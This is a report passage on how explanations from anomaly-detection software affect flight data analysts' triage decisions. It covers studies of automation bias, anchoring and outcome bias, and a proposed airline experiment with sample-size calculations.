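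In interviews after the 2024 study, the fraud analysts also asked for context. They wanted to see how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and they wanted the screen to use the explanation to make the relevant information more prominent. People in both fields asked for help finding evidence and comparing cases, which is the kind of help Delphi's reviewers got.

Analysts' preferences are a weak guide to what works. In the 2021 fraud study, analysts gave TreeInterpreter the most positive ratings of the three methods, but it had the lowest accuracy, though the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. There are few controlled tests of what security analysts request. For example, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes one with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves it to future work.

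### How far the results carry over to flight data

Flight data analysts have more to gain from a good pointer than the fraud analysts did. The fraud analysts took about a minute per payment, so even a perfect pointer could save them only seconds. The experts at Denver needed 13 minutes per flag, and those in Li's project needed at least 30 minutes per flight. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read would easily save more time than that if it let the analyst skip a few irrelevant plots.

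Explanations may also help more with flight data because there is more to search through. Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save time and effort mainly when there were many features, and their experiments had only 5 and 13. One landing approach in Li's data contained 6,279 readings. But having many features doesn't guarantee a benefit, because the retailer's model used 111 and explanations still didn't help the fraud analysts.

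A more basic difference is what the model's output means. A fraud score estimates what the analyst has to decide, so a fraud analyst can do reasonably well by following it. An anomaly score measures only how unusual the flight data are, so a safety analyst has more need of an explanation showing what was unusual, but must still judge whether it was dangerous.

The fraud studies could count correct decisions because the retailer later learned which payments were fraudulent. Airlines rarely get such confirmation about flagged flights, and the pilots in Li's study agreed only weakly on which flights were hazardous. Researchers would usually have to compare analysts' decisions with those of an expert panel, which may also be wrong.

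Errors by the panel make a real improvement harder to detect. Suppose that explanations raise the true share of correct decisions from 70% to 80%, but the panel gives the wrong answer for 15% of flags, regardless of what the analyst decides. The measured share without explanations would be

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64%

and with explanations it would be

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%

so a 10-point improvement would look like 7 points.

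Reviewers rated about 16% of Oehling and Barry's flags as relevant to safety, which is close to the 15% fraud rate in the 2024 study. An analyst who dismissed every flag would be right about 84% of the time, so airlines should not judge an explanation tool by the share of correct decisions alone.

### A test an airline could run

An airline could test explanations on old flags, with crew identities removed, without affecting any live decision. Suppose it has ten analysts and reviewers, and 60 flags that none of them has seen.

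1. **Establish the answers.** Two or three experts who won't take part in the test judge each flag separately, using the full recording, the weather and any crew report. They don't see the explanations. They then settle their differences, and the airline records where they disagreed.
2. **Add a few flags with known answers.** For example, the airline can copy an ordinary flight and make its accelerometer stick at 1.3 g. The right decision is then to dismiss the flag as a data fault.
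3. **Split the flags and the analysts.** Five analysts review the first 30 flags with explanations and the other 30 without. The other five do the reverse. Everyone sees the flags in a different random order, with the two conditions mixed.
4. **Keep everything else the same.** Both conditions show the flagged phase, the anomaly score, the traces and the analysts' usual tools. Only the explanation differs.
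5. **Record the decision before discussing it.** Analysts make their usual triage decision and say how sure they are.

With more analysts, the airline could add a third condition that highlights randomly chosen parameters. If random highlights helped as much as the real explanation, the benefit would not come from the explanation's content.

The airline should choose its measures before the test starts:

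| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Significant flags dismissed | Whether analysts miss fewer hazards |
| Harmless flags sent for investigation | Whether analysts waste less of other people's time |
| Total cost of both mistakes | Whether the overall balance improves |
| Time to a decision, including work passed to others | Whether analysts save time or just move the work elsewhere |
| Share correct when the analyst was sure | Whether higher confidence is justified |
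| Traces and weather reports opened | Whether analysts still check the evidence |

The total cost requires a judgment about how bad each mistake is. Suppose the airline decides that missing a significant flag is ten times as bad as a needless investigation. Out of 100 flags, 16 are significant. An analyst who dismisses all of them is right 84% of the time, at a cost of 160. Another investigates 12 of the 16 significant flags and 20 harmless ones. This analyst is right only 76% of the time, but the cost is

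4 × 10 + 20 × 1 = 60

which is much better.

The number of reviews needed depends on the size of the improvement. For a standard test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), the number per condition is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct decisions without and with explanations. To detect a rise from 70% to 80%, the airline needs

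7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

reviews per condition. For a rise from 70% to 75%, it would need about 1,250. If errors by the panel shrink the 10-point improvement to 7 points, as in the earlier example, it would need about 700.

This formula treats every review as independent, but reviews by the same analyst tend to resemble one another. The intraclass correlation measures how much. If each analyst works in only one condition and does 30 reviews, a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the required number by

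1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45

which raises 290 to about 710. That would take 24 analysts per condition, or 48 in total, and few airlines have that many.

In the proposed design, each analyst works in both conditions, so differences in general skill or caution mostly cancel out. Ten analysts reviewing 30 flags in each condition provide 300 reviews per condition, just over the 290 needed to detect a 10-point improvement. The analysis should still account for repeated reviews by the same analyst and of the same flag, which may somewhat increase the number of reviews needed. At 13 minutes per flag, each analyst would need 13 hours, which the airline could spread over several weeks.

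Missed hazards are harder to measure because, at the usual 16%, only about 10 of the 60 flags would be significant, giving 50 reviews of significant flags per condition. The airline could choose flags so that half are significant, which would raise this to 150 reviews, and then weight the results to match the normal mix. Analysts may notice that hazards are unusually common and investigate more often, as they might in any test like the 2021 fraud study. The comparison would still be useful because this would happen in both conditions, but the error rates might not apply to normal work. Several airlines could also pool their results.

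Before anyone sees the data, the airline should write down what results would persuade it to adopt the tool. A reasonable rule is to adopt it if the total harm from mistakes falls, or if reviews get clearly faster and missed hazards stay below a preset limit. An increase in analysts' confidence should not count in the tool's favor unless they are also right more often when they say they are sure.

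## How can an explanation mislead an analyst, and what prevents it?

An explanation can make analysts more confident in a decision without making them more likely to get it right, as happened with the fraud analysts in 2024. Trust is a willingness to depend on a tool, confidence is how sure an analyst feels about one decision, and reliance is how far the analyst's decisions follow the tool. People's reported trust only loosely predicts their reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a trust questionnaire explained about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with an AI's advice.

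*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) calls the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations "automation bias". In triage, a flag is correct if the flight deserves follow-up, and wrong if the flight is harmless or the data are bad.

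Here is an invented example with 50 flags of each kind:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted (of 50) | 35 | 40 |
| Wrong flags accepted (of 50) | 15 | 20 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 70 | 70 |
| Decisions the analyst felt sure about (of 100) | 50 | 65 |

The explanation raises the analyst's acceptance rate by ten percentage points for both kinds of flag. The analyst feels sure more often but is no better at telling the two kinds apart.

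The same shift can raise or lower the share of right decisions, depending on how many flags are correct. If 84% of flags were correct, the share would rise from 70% to 77%. If only 16% were correct, close to Oehling and Barry's figure, it would fall to 63%. The extra investigations might still be worthwhile if missed hazards are much worse than wasted effort, but an airline could get them by telling analysts to investigate more.

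*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Adding written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on agreement did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

### When any explanation will do

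People often take an explanation as a sign of competence, regardless of what it says, according to studies reviewed in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024). Vered, Livni and colleagues tested explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*. The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, although people finished faster and were often more accurate.

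In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people answered a question, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, people with no AI experience switched 73.3% of the time after reading a text explanation. People with AI experience switched 36.9% of the time after a text explanation and 59.0% of the time after a bar chart.

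Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people which of two models would better predict rental prices, based on charts of how much each feature mattered. Some of the charts were random, to serve as a placebo. People were right 61.6% of the time with SHAP charts and 54.8% with random ones. Charts from two simpler models that many researchers consider easy to interpret gave 50.9% and 54.2%, no better than the placebo.

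*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes the most relevant experiment for airlines, in which 32 professional pilots in a simulator chose where to divert. In one scenario, Hamburg closed about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, which looked sensible, but the software didn't consider traffic, and many other aircraft would also be heading there.

| What the software showed | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
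|---|---|
| Airport information only | 1 of 8 |
| Colored highlights on possible problems, before and during the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations, with highlights showing the reasons | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights before the emergency, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between 6 and 1 was statistically significant. The researchers had told every pilot that the AI considered only what was in its table, so a disclaimer was evidently not enough. The highlights also marked slightly wet runways at some airports in red. Many pilots who saw the highlights found the red hard to ignore, even though they judged the runways acceptable, while pilots without the highlights barely commented on the wet runways. Li's grid of red and green blocks could have the same effect on an analyst.

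Experts are somewhat less likely to be misled. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw an AI's label accepted it 66% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 76% for lay people.

However, more explanation doesn't always raise acceptance. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 air traffic controllers with advice on keeping two aircraft apart. The least transparent version showed only a suggested heading. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third also added text giving the separation distance the software was aiming for.

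Transparency had no significant overall effect, though acceptance tended to be lower with more explanation. In one scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual separation was close to the software's changed the result by a median of 0 nautical miles, while the others changed it by 2.57. The explanation apparently helped controllers see where they disagreed with the software. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help people judge whether advice suits the situation, which may lead them to reject it.

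### The first parameter on the list

Software usually lists parameters by contribution, so the analyst sees the largest contributor first. This may anchor the analyst, so that later evidence changes the first impression too little.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested the effect of order by showing people a number either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. The distance from the number to their estimate averaged 51% of the distance from the number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% when it came last. The number therefore influenced estimates more when people saw it first.

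Pilots are also prone to anchoring. Walmsley (2016), in *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions*, gave 101 pilots in training a good or poor forecast, then asked them to judge the weather from a cockpit image. They put the cloud at 2,374 feet on average after a good forecast and 1,602 feet after a poor one, although the weather in the images was the same. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a forecast is evidence about the weather. The top parameter on a list is also evidence, but an analyst may give it too much weight.

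Not every study finds a large effect. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) found only a small order effect in two experiments, with 713 participants in total, in which people judged a series of explanations in one session. The experiments tested the order of cases but not the order of parameters within one explanation.

First impressions of the whole tool may matter more. According to the 2024 survey, Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths early made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses early relied more on themselves but underestimated the system. An airline could therefore encourage over-reliance by training analysts only on the detector's best finds.

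Software could instead list the unusual parameters in the order they left the normal range. The analyst would then see at once whether the speed rose before or after the flaps were due. This might reduce anchoring, but nobody appears to have tested it.

### A contribution read as a cause

Most attribution methods measure associations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold. But in interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a guide to designing explanations, some participants assumed that feature contributions were causal, and participants tended to act on the highest-ranked features first.

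In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants usually read the ranking of features correctly because the explanation showed it directly. But when they wanted to know something the explanation didn't show, they filled the gap with plausible assumptions. Some explanations had curves showing how a prediction would change as one feature varied. All the participants tried to judge which feature mattered most from the slope or shape of these curves, but the curves don't show that. They also assumed that a trend for one applicant would hold for others.

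An analyst who sees late flaps listed first could likewise conclude that they caused the high speed. Clearer wording may help a little. "Flap position added most to the score" is harder to misread than "main factor: late flaps", especially if the next line gives the speed when the flaps were due.

### Knowing how the flight ended

Analysts see the whole recording, including the landing, while the crew had to decide without knowing what would happen. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result. Hindsight bias is believing afterward that the result was more predictable than it was.

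Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023), in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, asked 60 instrument-rated pilots to judge decisions in four scenarios. In one scenario, a crew continued an approach despite heavy rain on the radar (Dolan, 2024, *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*). The flight landed safely in one version and met a downdraft that forced an escape maneuver in the other. Pilots rated the same decisions as better and less risky when the outcome was good, and said they would be more likely to make them. Pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command showed the same bias as those with fewer.

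Good outcomes can mislead analysts just as badly. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes a study by Walmsley and Gilbey in which 142 pilots read about flights that took off into doubtful weather. They rated pilots who entered cloud but managed to turn back much like pilots who had no trouble. In a second experiment, 62 pilots predicted how three flights would end. Ten days later, after learning that a flight had landed safely or crashed, they tended to remember having thought that outcome more likely than they actually had. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience.

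Most flagged flights land safely, so outcome bias will probably lead analysts to dismiss too many close calls. After a hard landing, it could lead them to blame ordinary handling. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Traps for investigators* treats phrases such as "the pilot should have" as a sign of hindsight bias. FlightLLM's advice that the pilot should flare earlier is close to that wording, and an analyst could easily copy it into a report.

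Software could help by hiding what the recording shows after the crew's decision until the analyst has judged that decision from what the crew could have known at the time. This would suit debriefs and training reviews better than quick triage, where the analyst needs to see how close the flight came to harm.

### A good story about a bad sensor

Suppose an accelerometer sticks at 1.3 g and the explanation lists vertical acceleration first. An analyst who knows the day was windy may conclude that the aircraft hit turbulence. The wind and the explanation are both consistent with turbulence, so the analyst has little reason to check the sensor. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

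Researchers don't appear to have tested analysts on faulty flight data. However, a small study of air traffic controllers suggests that experts can catch a bad reason if they can check it. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched an AI agent called Hawk manage simulated traffic while a display showed which aircraft it treated as relevant. Hawk treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots and concluded that the agent was too cautious. They were thinking aloud in a trial of the display, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes they would miss in normal work.

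For the stuck accelerometer, the equivalent check would be to plot the signal before takeoff, when the aircraft was stationary. If it already read 1.3 g, turbulence did not cause the reading. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more often reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, and people who already doubt the AI may check the evidence more.

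### Whether people understand a correct explanation

An explanation can also mislead because the analyst doesn't understand it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Participants saw a line graph with highlighted regions, much like a shaded strip over a flight trace, and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. They had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it.

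The AI's choice depended on local peaks or troughs in the line. The researchers controlled how much the highlighting overlapped with the regions that mattered:

| Correctness of the highlighting | Average share of predictions right | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfect highlighting, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, and many of the others did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Of those 23, 11 couldn't describe the rule. When the highlighting was 70% correct or less, nobody got more than 75% right. The difference between 85% and 100% correct highlighting was inconclusive, so a small loss of faithfulness may or may not matter.

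People were poor judges of their own understanding. When the highlighting was perfect, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 40% and 37% still agreed when they saw the two worst versions. If an airline asks analysts whether an explanation is clear, many could therefore say yes even when it is little more than half right.

By design, the participants had no prior knowledge of the task. A flight data analyst knows what a flare looks like and would probably do better with a highlighted pitch trace. But the highlighting shows only where to look, so the analyst still has to find the pattern. A short label such as "nose came up late" would save that step, provided the software had checked it against the recording.

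### Deciding before seeing the reason

One remedy is to have analysts judge a flag before they see the model's reason for it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting an answer. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), there is fairly good evidence that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in simple, one-off decisions. But the paper also cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence, in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

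*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, the cognitive forcing functions that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Some of the pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study nevertheless suggested seeing recommendations only after reaching their own decision. One compared this to a captain who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving his own, so that the first officer doesn't just agree.

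A less strict approach gave pilots highlights before the emergency and recommendations during it. They could study nearby airports during normal flight, so many already had a plan when the recommendation appeared. In a medical emergency, they decided about 82 seconds faster than pilots who had only the recommendations. They also overlooked the traffic at Hanover less often, 3 times out of 8 compared with 6 out of 8. With eight pilots per group, both differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that thinking first need not slow the decision.

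In triage, hiding the whole explanation would throw away its main benefit, which is to direct the analyst to the right part of a long recording. A compromise is to reveal it in two steps:

1. Show the flagged phase and the moment when the flight became unusual, with the traces and baseline bands.
2. Have the analyst record a provisional decision and a few words of explanation.
3. Reveal which parameters contributed most, along with any evidence that doesn't fit.
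4. Record the final decision.

If the second step took two minutes per flag, it would take 20 minutes a day for ten flags. An airline could reduce this time by using the procedure only for a random sample of flags and for those that could lead to action affecting a crew's training record or an operating procedure.

The two decisions also let an airline measure reliance directly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts how often people accept an AI's advice after first disagreeing with it, separately for right and wrong advice. If analysts change their minds equally often in both cases, the explanation persuades them without helping them tell right advice from wrong. The paper also finds that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. An airline could do this with a classifier that predicts operational significance, but not with a plain anomaly score.

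### Contrary evidence, uncertainty and harmless look-alikes

Telling people to consider the alternative doesn't seem to be enough. Walmsley gave about half of the 101 pilots a short lecture on anchoring and other biases, with advice on how to counter them. Their cloud estimates still differed by 726 feet between good and poor forecasts, compared with 813 feet for pilots without the lecture, and that reduction was not significant. In another task, pilots chose evidence three times to test whether they could safely continue. Those who had the lecture chose the evidence against continuing 1.06 times on average, compared with 1.19 for the others and 1 expected by chance.

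Analysts have less work to do when the software shows them specific contrary evidence. Studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people over-relied on an AI less when given reasons it might be wrong than when given ordinary explanations. The paper proposes giving such reasons mainly when a user's trust is high, because constant objections could make people reject good advice. For a flag, the software might show that the wind shifted just before the speed rose, or that a related sensor gave a conflicting reading. It should also show evidence against dismissing the flag, such as a descent rate that stayed high after the wind settled.

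Stating uncertainty may also help. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which showing a model's confidence helped people rely on it appropriately, but they warn that this depends on well-calibrated confidence, which is often hard to achieve. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing confidence significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness, while text and visual explanations did not. However, people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

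An anomaly score doesn't measure the probability that a flight matters. A statement based on the airline's own records, such as "reviewers found 6 of the last 40 similar flags significant", would be more useful. Software can also warn analysts when repeating the calculation changes the order of the top parameters.

A tool can also decline to explain a flag when the evidence is weak. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who had seen an AI abstain had about 2.6 times the odds of later accepting its advice when their own first answer was wrong, though this result was only borderline significant. Non-experts showed no such effect. The AI's advice was always appropriate in the tasks compared, so the study shows that abstention can reduce under-reliance, but not whether it helps people reject bad advice.

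Showing analysts similar flights that proved harmless could reduce false alarms, particularly for routine events such as takeoffs at reduced power, but it could also make outcome bias worse. Ten hurried approaches that ended safely on long, dry runways don't show that an eleventh was safe on a short, wet one. The software should therefore choose similar flights without regard to how they ended, include any that reviewers found significant, and show the runway and weather for each. An analyst could then ask what prevented harm on those flights and whether it was present on the flagged flight.

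### The case for trust

There is a good argument that this caution misses the bigger problem, which is that a correct flag is useless if nobody opens it. Delphi's reviewers gave up on their conventional alerts altogether, and an airline's analysts could do the same with a detector if they can't see why it flagged a flight.

Suppose 16 of 100 flags are significant and an analyst investigates 70% of the significant flags she opens. If she distrusts the tool and opens a random half of its flags, she will investigate about 6 of the 16. If an explanation persuades her to open every flag, she will investigate about 11, even if her judgment is no better. *Adjust for Trust* also describes supporting explanations as effective when a user's trust is low.

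Trust also matters when introducing a tool. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 11 of the 32 pilots rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful, while all of them accepted the highlights, which they considered less patronizing. Analysts may likewise prefer a tool that points out evidence to one that gives a verdict. Less experienced users may need particular care. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, 2026), they reported a greater impact from explanations than experts did.

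However, the argument supports getting analysts to open flags, not getting them to agree with the explanation. Trust can also be a poor way to choose between displays. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six kinds of explanation chart, including SHAP and LIME, for biased models. The better people understood a chart, the less they trusted the model, which was the right response. An airline that picked the most trusted display could therefore pick one that hides the detector's faults.

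The pilots' questions suggest that telling users what the software takes into account is a better way to earn trust. Only three of the 32 asked why it gave a particular recommendation, while 17 asked exactly what it took into account, such as whether the flight time included the approach. An anomaly detector, for example, might use speed, height and flight path but have no data on flaps, weight or wind. An analyst who knows this can judge which flags to take seriously and which traces to open before deciding.
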